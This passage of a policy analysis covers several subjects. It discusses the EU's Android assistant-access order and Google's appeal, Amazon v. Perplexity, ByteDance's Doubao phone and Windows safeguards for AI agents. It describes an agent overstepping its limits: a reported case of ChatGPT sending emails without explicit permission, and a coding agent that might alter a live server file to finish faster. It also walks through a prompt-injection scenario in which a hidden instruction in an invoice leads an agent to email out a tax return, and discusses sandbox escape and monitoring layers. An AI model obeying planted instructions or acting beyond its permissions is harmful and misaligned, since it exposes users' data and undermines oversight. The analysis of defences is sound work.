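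Agreeing on tests could remove some of the vagueness. Bologa proposes giving an assistant an ordinary job, such as rearranging a meeting, and introducing problems. The invitation would contain malicious instructions, something would try to send the user's data to an unapproved service, and the user would withdraw permission to read the calendar partway through. Independent certifiers and the Commission would see the detailed results. Some tests should involve no attacker. A researcher reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission, after they had told it only to "continue".

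Bologa would put Google's own assistant through the same tests for comparable abilities, which would help with the conflict of interest. If Google set the standard so high that ChatGPT failed, Gemini might fail too, and Google would have to fix Gemini or lose the features. But developers can train an assistant to pass published tests, so certifiers would need to keep changing the details, which brings back some of the discretion that Wolters Kluwer dislikes.

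### Does a competition law suit agents?

The case for using the DMA rests on how people use phones. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that because most people carry only one mobile device, an AI company needs access to that device to serve them. The alternative, an ordinary antitrust case, could take a decade.

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, told the Commission that the draft measures did not match how people use AI on their phones. It thinks the competition that matters is between Google and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It expects that competition to weaken if Google has to share deep integration, one of the features that set Android apart.

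The usage figures give this argument some support. ChatGPT is still ahead of Gemini, and Claude has grown quickly, though neither has a special place in Android. But nearly all of that use is conversation, which needs little from an operating system. Ordering groceries across two apps needs much more, and on Android no assistant that users installed themselves could do it as Gemini can. ChatGPT's popularity as a chatbot doesn't show that it could keep its users once they expect an assistant to act for them.

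A more practical doubt is whether rivals will want the access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critique from a technology blog, notes that the DMA led Apple to build an elaborate system for other companies' browser engines on iPhones, but nobody has released a browser engine that uses it. A browser maker would have had to maintain a separate product for the EU. The blog says Google will most likely spend years on interfaces that the big assistants don't use. But adding functions to an existing Android app should be much less work than building a browser, and Google could make the new interfaces available worldwide.

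The same critique predicts that new Android AI features will reach Europeans late or never, because Google must open them to rivals as soon as it launches them there. This is a real drawback, and Siri AI's absence from European iPhones makes the prediction easy to believe. The blog also says Google might remove Gemini's special access instead of sharing it, but that the measures probably don't allow this. Its claim that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to rival assistants is wrong for the five restricted features, but nearly right for the other six.

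Apple (2026) also filed objections to the April draft, although the case has no legal effect on Apple. It warned that phones could record people by accident and that the draft could conflict with EU cybersecurity law. Google now makes some of the same points, unsurprisingly, since both companies stand to lose from the same rule. Bologa rightly concludes from their shared interest that regulators should test the security claims and be prepared to find that some are true.

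EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of European think tanks, suggested a compromise before the final decision. Every app would have ordinary access, but deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission adopted something like these tiers but left the standards to Google. A public standard would avoid having Google set requirements for its own competitors, but no adequate one exists yet. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in December 2025, but according to Kleidermacher and Liderman, they do not address the particular threats to agents. Google's terms may therefore be the most detailed rules available for phone agents for the next year or two.

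Even if Google runs the scheme fairly, Article 6(7) covers only whether rivals have what Gemini has, not how much power any assistant should have over a phone. If screen automation is unsafe in Gemini, equal access will give the same unsafe power to several more companies. How much power assistants should have is more naturally a question for the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office has sent more than 30 AI companies information requests under that Act, some about safety and security, and Bologa wants the competition officials to use the answers when they review Google's terms.

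### The appeal

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in whole or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. Google is also fighting a second order, issued the same day as the Android decision, which requires it to share search data with competing search engines and some chatbots from January 2027. Most of Google's public argument has been about the search data order. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, on the harm to privacy if other companies obtain people's searches. He said the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections".

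An appeal to the General Court does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, and Digital Policy Alert lists no such order. The court often takes two years or more to rule, so rival assistants could be operating Android phones well before it decides whether the Commission's order was lawful. As of early December 2026, Google's draft certification terms were still due on 1 February.

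## When a service refuses an agent: Amazon v. Perplexity and ByteDance's phone

The Commission's order requires Google to let rival assistants operate Android apps, but it does not require app makers to accept them. A shop, a bank or a messaging service may want no agents at all, or only its own. Two disputes have tested how far services can go in refusing agents. In the United States, Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, because Perplexity's browser could shop in customers' Amazon accounts. In China, several of the largest apps turned away a phone with an agent from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, within days of the phone's release.

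### How a browser agent works

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome. Unlike an ordinary browser, it has an optional agent, called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to buy batteries on Amazon, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out the next step and returns an instruction, such as to click on a search result. The Assistant clicks, the browser fetches the next page, and the cycle repeats until the batteries are paid for.

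*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the appeals court found the clearest account of the system in a brief by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, together with Mozilla and others. On that account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The Assistant can buy things because it shares the user's browsing session. A shop recognises a logged-in customer by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the model does not need access to the cookie or the password, because the browser supplies them whether the user or the model clicks. The shop doesn't have to build anything for the agent or agree to its visit. With Apple's App Intents, by contrast, an app's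 maker decides which actions to offer.

Google began offering its own agent in Chrome to paying American subscribers in January 2026. The agent works in a similar cycle, with the pages on the user's computer and a Gemini model in Google's data centres. A second model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text hidden on the page cannot easily mislead it. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task and prompts the user to confirm purchases. A shop can't check that these safeguards work, but it has more to lose from a dispute with Google, which makes the browser most people use and sends the shop many of its customers.

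### From a warning to an injunction

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet existed. According to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity had let subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon objected in November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, at first only to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan, and Amazon soon noticed it shopping in the store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

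The complaint about disguise concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to websites. Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Educated Guesswork considers this less damning than it sounds. Websites have often given unfamiliar browsers worse pages, so the browser Vivaldi also mostly sends Chrome's string. Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari for the same historical reason.

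But Amazon also wanted to know whether a person or software was using the browser to shop. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Perplexity's reluctance is understandable, since Amazon had already said it would not let the Assistant in.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but it also allows a civil claim against someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

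On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), she reasoned that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had collected.

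The judge's order never took effect. She delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the hold. Comet's users could therefore keep sending it to Amazon throughout the appeal, unless Amazon's technical defences blocked it.

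### Who "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Chesney had concentrated on whether Comet had authorisation, but the appeals judges first considered who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to WSGR, another law firm, they concluded that the user was, with the Assistant's help. They found that Perplexity did not communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser did, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to using the Assistant as a tool to gain entry. They ruled out the Assistant because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool.

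The court also read the law narrowly because the same words apply in criminal cases, where courts resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Amazon's interpretation might have made it a crime for customers to use an agent to buy batteries. The judges treated the Power Ventures case as different because the company had itself caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, they did not have to decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that the shop has banned.

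Amazon's lawyer made a good point at the hearing in June. The shopping would stop if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer were cut, so the user could not be doing it alone. Educated Guesswork replies that this is only a result of the current design. Perplexity could instead supply a smaller model that runs on the user's own machine, and Amazon would probably be no happier.

The same reply is also a problem for the court's test. A company could instruct a customer's browser to do things she never asked for, and all the traffic would still come from her computer. The court left room for such cases. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the site directly.

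| Agent | What contacts the shop | What the shop sees | Who "accesses" the shop under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | A browser on the user's computer | A logged-in customer who seems to be using Chrome | The user |
| Chrome's agent | A browser on the user's computer | A logged-in customer using Chrome, unless Google adds a label | Probably the user |
| A cloud agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots | A browser in a data centre | A customer logging in from a data centre | Undecided |

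WSGR advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. This is sound legal advice, but it may make agents harder to supervise. The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents in the customer's own browser, where they look much like the customer, rather than from a data centre, whose traffic a shop can often recognise.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They were unconvinced by its security concerns and by its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused.

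### What Amazon can still do

The court ruled that Perplexity probably did not break two anti-hacking laws, but it did not give Perplexity a right to access Amazon's store. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

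Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won on the CFAA issue in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. Ropes & Gray recount that the district court found later that year that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon's position is a little harder, because its Conditions of Use are mainly an agreement with its customers. It may have to show that Perplexity is also bound by those terms, or that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break them. It could also act against the customers themselves. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible, and worries that people could face serious liability just for failing to check each site's terms.

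Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended heavily on how Comet communicates, so new evidence on that point could affect more than the contract claim. The judges had only the record from an early stage of the case, and they ruled on Amazon's likelihood of success.

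Amazon had meanwhile started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store were told that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse keeps login details in secure storage and cannot see them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

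Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has not always followed the principle. Its Buy for Me feature buys products for customers from other retailers' websites. In January 2026, small shops complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

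### ByteDance's phone

ByteDance released its agent on 1 December 2025, less than a month after Amazon sued Perplexity. The agent is part of Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and came on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. ByteDance called the phone a technical preview and sold it in small numbers for 3,499 yuan, about $500. A user could ask Doubao to find the cheapest seller of a product, and it would open one shopping app after another in the background, compare prices and fill in the order.

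Doubao read the screen and imitated taps, much as Android's own screen automation does. To do this, it used a permission that Android reserves for software the phone's manufacturer has approved, so an app from an ordinary app store cannot get it. ByteDance got the permission by working with ZTE, but it had no such arrangement with the companies whose apps Doubao was operating.

Within two days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or warning of an abnormal login environment. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the phone might have triggered its existing security measures. ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December. Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and some banking apps also resisted. On 5 December ByteDance said it would stop Doubao from operating banking and payment apps, restrict it in some games, and keep it out of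 schemes that pay people for using an app. It asked the industry for clear rules instead of blanket refusals.

ByteDance is far larger than Perplexity but gave way much sooner. One reason is that its users had more to lose. If Amazon blocks a shopper's agent, the shopper can buy elsewhere or place the order themselves. In China, losing access to WeChat can cut someone off from friends, colleagues and a means of payment, and few people would risk that to save time on an order. The phone was probably also easier to recognise than Comet, because it was a single model with unusual system software.

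Tencent had a serious privacy argument. In January 2026 its chief executive, Pony Ma, told employees that sending recordings of people's screens to the cloud was unsafe and irresponsible. A WeChat screen shows messages from people who never agreed to let ByteDance process them. ByteDance said it did not store screen content on its servers or train models on it, but the people who sent those messages had no way to check.

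Alibaba, which owns Taobao and is closely tied to Alipay, was building its own alternative to Doubao. In mid-January 2026 it connected its assistant, Qwen, to Taobao, Alipay and its travel and map services, so that people could order and pay within a chat. This is safer than letting an outside assistant imitate a user's taps, so Alibaba's move does not show that the security objections to Doubao were a pretext. But it left shoppers with an assistant whose owner has little reason to send them to competitors.

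ByteDance had little support in Chinese law. In 2021 the industry ministry had told internet companies to stop blocking links to each other's services, but an agent operates another company's app for the user rather than just sending her to it. An amended competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids companies from bypassing technical protections to obtain data that another company lawfully holds. Work on Chinese industry standards has favoured "dual authorisation", under which an agent needs the consent of both the user and the app. Amazon argued for much the same principle in California.

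The American dispute has been slower, but other companies can learn more from it because both sides had to present evidence and the judges explained their decision. Developers can now design agents with that decision in mind. EFF says developers it advises often worry about the CFAA, even when they only make tools that help people use websites in new ways. The ruling removes some of that fear in the western states. In China, outsiders still do not know which checks the phone triggered, or whether anyone at Tencent chose to trigger them. In practice, though, the two disputes have left Amazon and WeChat with similar power, since both can turn away any agent they can detect.

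### The case for agents that users control

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued in 2025 that people need "agent advocates", which users control and which serve their interests. They contrast these with "platform agents", run by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or by firms trying to replace those companies. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave the platforms. To avoid this, they want capable models that the platforms do not own, common standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

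Shopping illustrates the conflict of interest. Many Amazon searches return "sponsored" products, which sellers pay to place near the top, and Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An agent could skip the ads and rank products by what the customer cares about. Amazon says that agents degrade its personalised shopping experience, but some customers may want to use an agent to avoid that experience.

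People have long used browsers to block ads, enlarge text, translate pages or have them read aloud, often without asking the website. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site can dictate its visitors' software through its terms of service, it can ban ad blockers just as Amazon bans Comet. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported Perplexity in the appeal, is concerned for researchers and journalists who use automated tools to study platforms.

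But Perplexity is an imperfect example of an agent advocate. Its model runs on its own servers, which receive images of the customer's account pages. In late 2024 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, described a future in which merchants would compete for an agent's attention out of the user's sight. An agent that took money from sellers in that way would have the same conflict of interest as Amazon's search page, and the customer might find the conflict harder to notice.

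### The case for the services

Services have good reasons of their own to object to agents, starting with fraud. A shop or bank often detects a stolen account through behavior unlike the owner's, such as moving through pages unusually fast or sending goods to a new address. An honest agent may do both. If the service relaxes its checks for agents, thieves can pose as agents, but keeping the checks will lock out real customers. Web pages and product listings can also contain instructions that hijack an agent. Educated Guesswork doubts that hijacking is a bigger threat to Amazon than ordinary browser flaws or card fraud, but a customer whose order goes wrong will probably ask the shop for a refund.

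Agents can also burden a service and its other customers. A person comparing kettles might open ten pages, while an agent could open several hundred to save her a dollar. Advertisers pay to reach people, so Amazon has to filter out visits by software. The problem is worse when goods are scarce. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for Hannah Montana concerts before ordinary fans could. The brokers had presumably agreed to use the software, but their consent didn't protect the fans.

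Identification would help with both problems. A service that knows which visits come from agents can limit the agents' speed, watch for a fault in one company's product and warn the customers affected. Without identification, an investigation is much harder. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* points out that records of what an agent did may be divided between the user's device, her account and the AI company's systems. Amazon's logs would show that an order came from a logged-in account, but perhaps not whether the user or Comet placed it.

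These are strong arguments for making agents identify themselves and for limiting what they do. They are weaker arguments for excluding an agent that identifies itself, browses at a reasonable pace and has its user confirm each payment. To justify excluding such an agent, Amazon relies on the broader claim that a business may choose how it sells. That claim is persuasive for a restaurant that does not want to deal with a delivery app, but less persuasive for a service that people cannot easily do without, such as their bank or, in China, WeChat.

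### Access in exchange for identification

A fair rule would let a customer delegate to an agent anything she may do in her own account, as long as the agent identifies itself. The service could still restrict agents in proportion to a real problem. If they were overloading its systems, for example, it might slow them down before banning them. The rule needs both permission and identification, because Amazon has little reason to admit agents it cannot recognise, and Perplexity has little reason to label its agent if the label only makes it easier to block.

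Developers can already label their agents reliably. A user-agent string is plain text that anyone can copy, but a developer can also sign each request cryptographically, and an impostor cannot forge that signature without the developer's secret key. OpenAI has used such signatures for its ChatGPT agent since 2025. A signature shows who runs the agent, but not whether the agent is doing what the customer asked.

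Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has sponsored legislation on delegation since 2019, when he introduced the ACCESS Act with Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States to let a user appoint an outside agent to manage her content, interactions and settings. The agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and protect her data, and could not profit at her expense. A platform could cut off an agent that had not registered or that repeatedly helped with fraud.

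Registration with a public body would avoid the conflict of interest in Android's certification scheme, where Google sets the standards for its rivals. But the 2019 bill came before today's AI agents and mainly concerned social media. It probably would not cover a shop like Amazon's, and registering a company would reveal little about how vulnerable its latest model is to hidden instructions. Congress did not pass the bill in 2019 or after Warner reintroduced it in 2022. The EU has no general right of this kind either. Article 6(7) of the DMA applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, so it does not entitle Perplexity to access a European shop's website.

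The parties would also have to settle who pays. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, lists this as an open question, along with whether the big platforms will agree on rules and whether shoppers want agents at all. Meta's fee for chatbots on WhatsApp suggests that a right of access might be worth little if services could charge whatever they liked.

### Can the visited service oversee agents?

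The services that agents visit encounter a wider range of agents than most oversight points do, because an agent has to reach a shop to buy something there, whether it runs in Chrome, in a data centre or on an open-weight model at home. But each service can observe only its own part of a task. If an agent gathers someone's personal details from five websites and uses them to open a credit account at a sixth, none of the six can observe the whole fraud.

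Services are also well placed to stop a particular action without disabling the agent for everyone or understanding the model behind it. A bank can hold one payment and ask the customer about it through its own app, which an agent in her browser does not control. Amazon can cancel an order before it ships. A service cannot read the user's original request, but it can ask her about large payments and changes of address.

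Accountability is the main weakness. American law does not generally require a shop to explain why it blocked an agent, and Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping out agents that ignore its ads. A shop also does not have to tell a regulator when an agent has harmed customers. Banks are more accountable, because their supervisors already expect them to authenticate payments and investigate fraud, and in many countries they must refund victims. Regulators could extend those duties to agents without waiting for Congress or for a final judgment against Perplexity. They could start by having banks record which payments an agent made and report the ones that customers dispute.

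## Windows: what an operating system can record and stop

The operating system on a user's computer can record which files an agent opens and which programs it starts, activity that a shop or bank cannot observe. Microsoft has published a detailed design for this in Windows. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and others also run on Windows PCs and depend on Windows to open files and reach the internet, so Copilot's weak position among chatbots matters little here.

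A program on a PC normally has the same rights as the person who started it. An agent that works this way can open whatever its user can, and the system records everything it does under the user's name. If a folder of photographs disappears, nobody can tell from those records whether the user or the agent deleted it. Much of Microsoft's design is meant to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

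### The parts of the design

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced separate accounts for agents, starting with Copilot Actions, a feature that clicks and types in the user's apps. Windows can attach permissions and records to the agent's account. The agent works in its own workspace, a second Windows session with a separate desktop, where it can see little of what the user is doing. As a side effect, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), someone who tries to shut down the PC while Copilot is busy may get a warning that "someone else is still using this PC".

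An agent in its workspace can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, decide each time or refuse. The choice covers all six folders, so an agent that needs one file from Downloads may also get access to Documents. The agent can also use any app installed for all users of the PC, unless someone restricts that access.

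Agents often act through connectors, small programs that let them do things such as search a mailbox or send a message. Windows keeps a registry of connectors on the device. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), all traffic between agents and registered connectors passes through a gateway in Windows, and each connector runs in a contained environment with its own identity and audit trail. Microsoft's early plan for the registry required developers to sign their code, so that Windows could revoke a bad connector, and barred connectors from changing their tool definitions while running. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a connector that rewrote its description after approval could mislead the model. Users can still allow connectors that cannot run in a contained environment, through a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors" (Microsoft, *MCP server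 overview*).

The newest part is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network addresses an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a light version, which confines code the agent has just written, and a heavier one, which gives the agent a whole session and attributes everything in it to the agent's identity.

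Only an administrator can turn on the experimental accounts and workspaces, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the PC. Turning it off removes the separate account and workspace, but agents can still run as ordinary programs under the user's own account. Companies have a stronger control in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work devices. Intune can now mark a PC as noncompliant if it has a forbidden agent and block its access to company data until the user removes the agent (Microsoft, 2026).

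| Part | Release stage | Who gets it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts, workspaces and folder permissions | Preview (December 2025) | Volunteer testers; off by default |
| Registry of connectors | Preview | Testers and developers; containment on by default |
| Execution Containers | General release (October 2026) | Any developer; only for agents built to use them |
| Defender's scanning for prompt injection | Available (June 2026) | All Windows customers, including home users |
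| Blocking PCs that have forbidden agents | Public preview (November 2026) | Businesses; the administrator sets it up |
| Company limits on containers' file and network access | Rolling out (November 2026) | Businesses; only for supported agents |
| Agent 365, a central record of a company's agents | Launched in May 2026 | Businesses; many newer functions still in preview |

Burgerhout (2026) reviewed November's Intune announcements as an administrator in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* and found that almost everything was in preview or private preview. Home users have even less, just Defender's scanning and, if their agent's maker chose to use them, containers. The containers are also new. According to a prerelease version of the project's notes, stored in August 2026, some of the policies Microsoft's software generated were too permissive, and nobody should yet treat them as security boundaries.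 Microsoft said it would fix those policies before wider release, and made the containers generally available in October.

### A task and its log

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper asks an agent to find March's invoices in her Downloads folder, total them in a spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to a client. She has switched on the experimental features and given the agent permanent access to her folders. One invoice comes from a fraudster and contains a prompt injection with instructions to send a copy of her tax return to an outside address, and the agent follows them.

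| Step | What Windows could record | What that record would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the request | The agent's account became active | Her words, which the agent's own program handles |
| The agent reads the invoices | The account, file names and times | The hidden instruction in one of them |
| The agent consults its model | A connection to the developer's server | What the model received and how it chose the next step |
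| The agent opens the tax return | The account, file name and time | That nothing in her request called for this file |
| The agent sends two emails | Two uses of the email connector | What happens on the mail server and to the tax return afterwards |

The security company Origin reverse-engineered the registry software and found that it audits every interaction between agents and connectors and stores the user's consent decisions in a database. Microsoft's principles go further and call for a tamper-evident audit log, though only as something Windows "should" be able to provide.

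Even an incomplete log would help the bookkeeper show that the agent, not she, had opened the tax return. An investigator could work out which file the agent had read just before, and find the hidden text in the invoice itself. But the log would not have protected the tax return, because the agent had permission for every step.

A tighter limit on file access might have prevented the fraud without Windows having to detect it. If the agent had run in a container that could open only the Downloads folder, it could not have opened the tax return. Defender might also have detected the hidden instruction, though any scanner will miss some.

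Windows records less if the agent sends the messages through a webmail page, because it then handles only an encrypted connection to the mail company. A cloud agent such as one of OpenAI's Dots might leave no trace on her PC. Microsoft rents out cloud PCs for agents, and companies can manage those PCs through Intune, but an agent's developer can choose another company's servers.

### Why the operating system has the firmer grip

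To read a file, a program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the program's rights before handing over the data. A rule that the kernel enforces therefore also applies to any code the agent writes and any other program it starts. A rule in the agent's own program is easier to escape, because the agent may be able to edit the settings file that contains the rule or start a second program that does not apply it.

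*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of today's products for governing agents, most of which run inside the same process as the agent they are supposed to restrain. One of its examples is the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft describes as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". A checker of this kind can inspect the details an agent supplies when it calls a tool, but it can't reliably control what the tool then does, such as starting another program with greater powers.

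Microsoft makes much the same argument for its containers. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website and needs to read the live server's configuration file to understand the setup. The agent may then decide that changing the file is the quickest way to finish, which is narrowly reasonable but could take the site down. Whatever the model decides, the container's policy lets the agent read the file but not change it, and the agent cannot rewrite that policy.

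However, Zou and colleagues think that ordinary operating-system controls miss the typical ways agents go wrong. A hidden instruction in a web page is valid text and breaks no rule about files. If an attacker plants a false statement in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent copies it into a report a week later, the kernel handles an ordinary request to save a document. They compare these controls to a network firewall that checks where traffic comes from but cannot recognise a malicious database command inside it.

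Their remedy is another layer of the operating system that every agent would have to go through. It would verify which agent is acting and who authorised it, label outside content before the model reads it, and track where each item in the agent's memory came from. It would also compare the agent's permissions with the requests its programs make to the kernel. In the bookkeeper's case, the layer could label the invoice as untrusted and block anything in it from triggering an email.

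This design is attractive, but it requires the operating system to do more than mechanically check file permissions. Deciding whether a tax return belongs in an email to a client takes judgement, and a cautious system would also block legitimate attachments. The layer would have to process everything the agent reads, including private messages. Zou and colleagues argue that people would give agents more freedom inside a boundary they could rely on, which seems plausible. They list an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as their contributions, but no trial with users.

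The kernel's control also has limits. Microsoft cites research showing that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. For riskier work, it plans to use "micro-VMs", small virtual computers that the processor's hardware keeps separate. Mistakes in kernel-level software can also be very expensive, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed.

### What the user can see and stop

The bookkeeper could have prevented the loss herself if the agent had shown her the second email before sending it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* examined what 22 publicly available agents show their users. The agents came from research papers, product releases and open-source projects, and all of them work in several steps and use tools or take actions. Three researchers divided up the agents and looked for recurring designs, and the team identified six that a regulator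 could require.

Many agents display their reasoning, plans and actions as a sequence of steps. This helps users catch mistakes, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Another design lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it, but this can leave a task half-finished. Stopping an agent after it has cancelled one flight but before it has booked the next could be worse than letting it continue.

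A third design is "watch mode", in which the agent requires user supervision on sensitive sites such as a bank's. OpenAI's agent also stops taking its regular screenshots on these sites. The study compares watch mode to Tesla's driver assistance, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but cannot guarantee that they are paying attention.

Some systems let users write their own rules, such as requiring the agent to ask before every purchase, and some let users read and correct what the agent remembers about them. Another design, for agents with deep access to a computer, shows users that the agent is working in a sandbox and, ideally, whether anything has leaked out of it.

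Microsoft plans to let users authorise, monitor and take over what the agent does in the agent workspace. But the workspace exists so that people can do something else while the agent works, and someone writing a letter on her own desktop will probably not be watching the agent's desktop. A rule that the agent must ask before it emails a file is likely to be more useful to her than a live view.

The study recommends that regulators start with the designs developers have least reason to adopt. Many developers already show an agent's steps because users like it, but few report on the condition of the sandbox. An inspector could check for such displays without seeing the source code, much as anyone can check that a marketing email has an unsubscribe link. The inspector would still have to find out whether the display was accurate, since a display that wrongly shows a broken sandbox as working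 is worse than none. The study calls for public AI safety institutes and independent testers to verify that each feature works. It also calls for evidence of how people respond to such rules, which its own survey of designs cannot supply. Europe's cookie banners show that people can learn to click through notices.

### Who may read the records

The bookkeeper administers her own PC, so its records are hers to inspect. On some of the platforms that Agent 365 connects to, according to Microsoft (2026), an employee's employer can see what an agent was asked, what it did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. The employer may therefore have the user's request, which the log on the bookkeeper's PC lacks. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents with Agent 365 by November 2026. For coding agents on staff computers, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*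 says IT departments can see what the agent did and which tools and resources it used.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, The Next Web reported. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. Microsoft's Intune team similarly calls agents "a new class of insider threat actor".

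A company can limit which accounts its finance officer uses, require a second signature on large payments and keep a record of both without knowing what she is thinking. Similar controls suit software whose reasons are hard to establish. Microsoft is also introducing agent-specific controls that let a company restrict an employee's risky agent without restricting her own access, so she can keep working.

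An employee might ask an agent to summarise her letters to a union or find a clinic near the office, and her employer could then read the request in the agent's log. One of Microsoft's principles for Windows is that an administrator should have no special access to an agent that acts for somebody else. An employer could respect that principle by never directing the agent and still learn a good deal about the employee from the log.

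In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. The pictures stayed on the PC, but security researchers showed that malicious software running under the user's account could read Recall's database. Others worried that abusive partners who knew the password could read it too. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the data, required users to verify their identity before opening it, and left the feature off unless they turned it on. Recall reached ordinary users in April 2025. The next month the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, because Recall could also capture messages from people who had never agreed to it.

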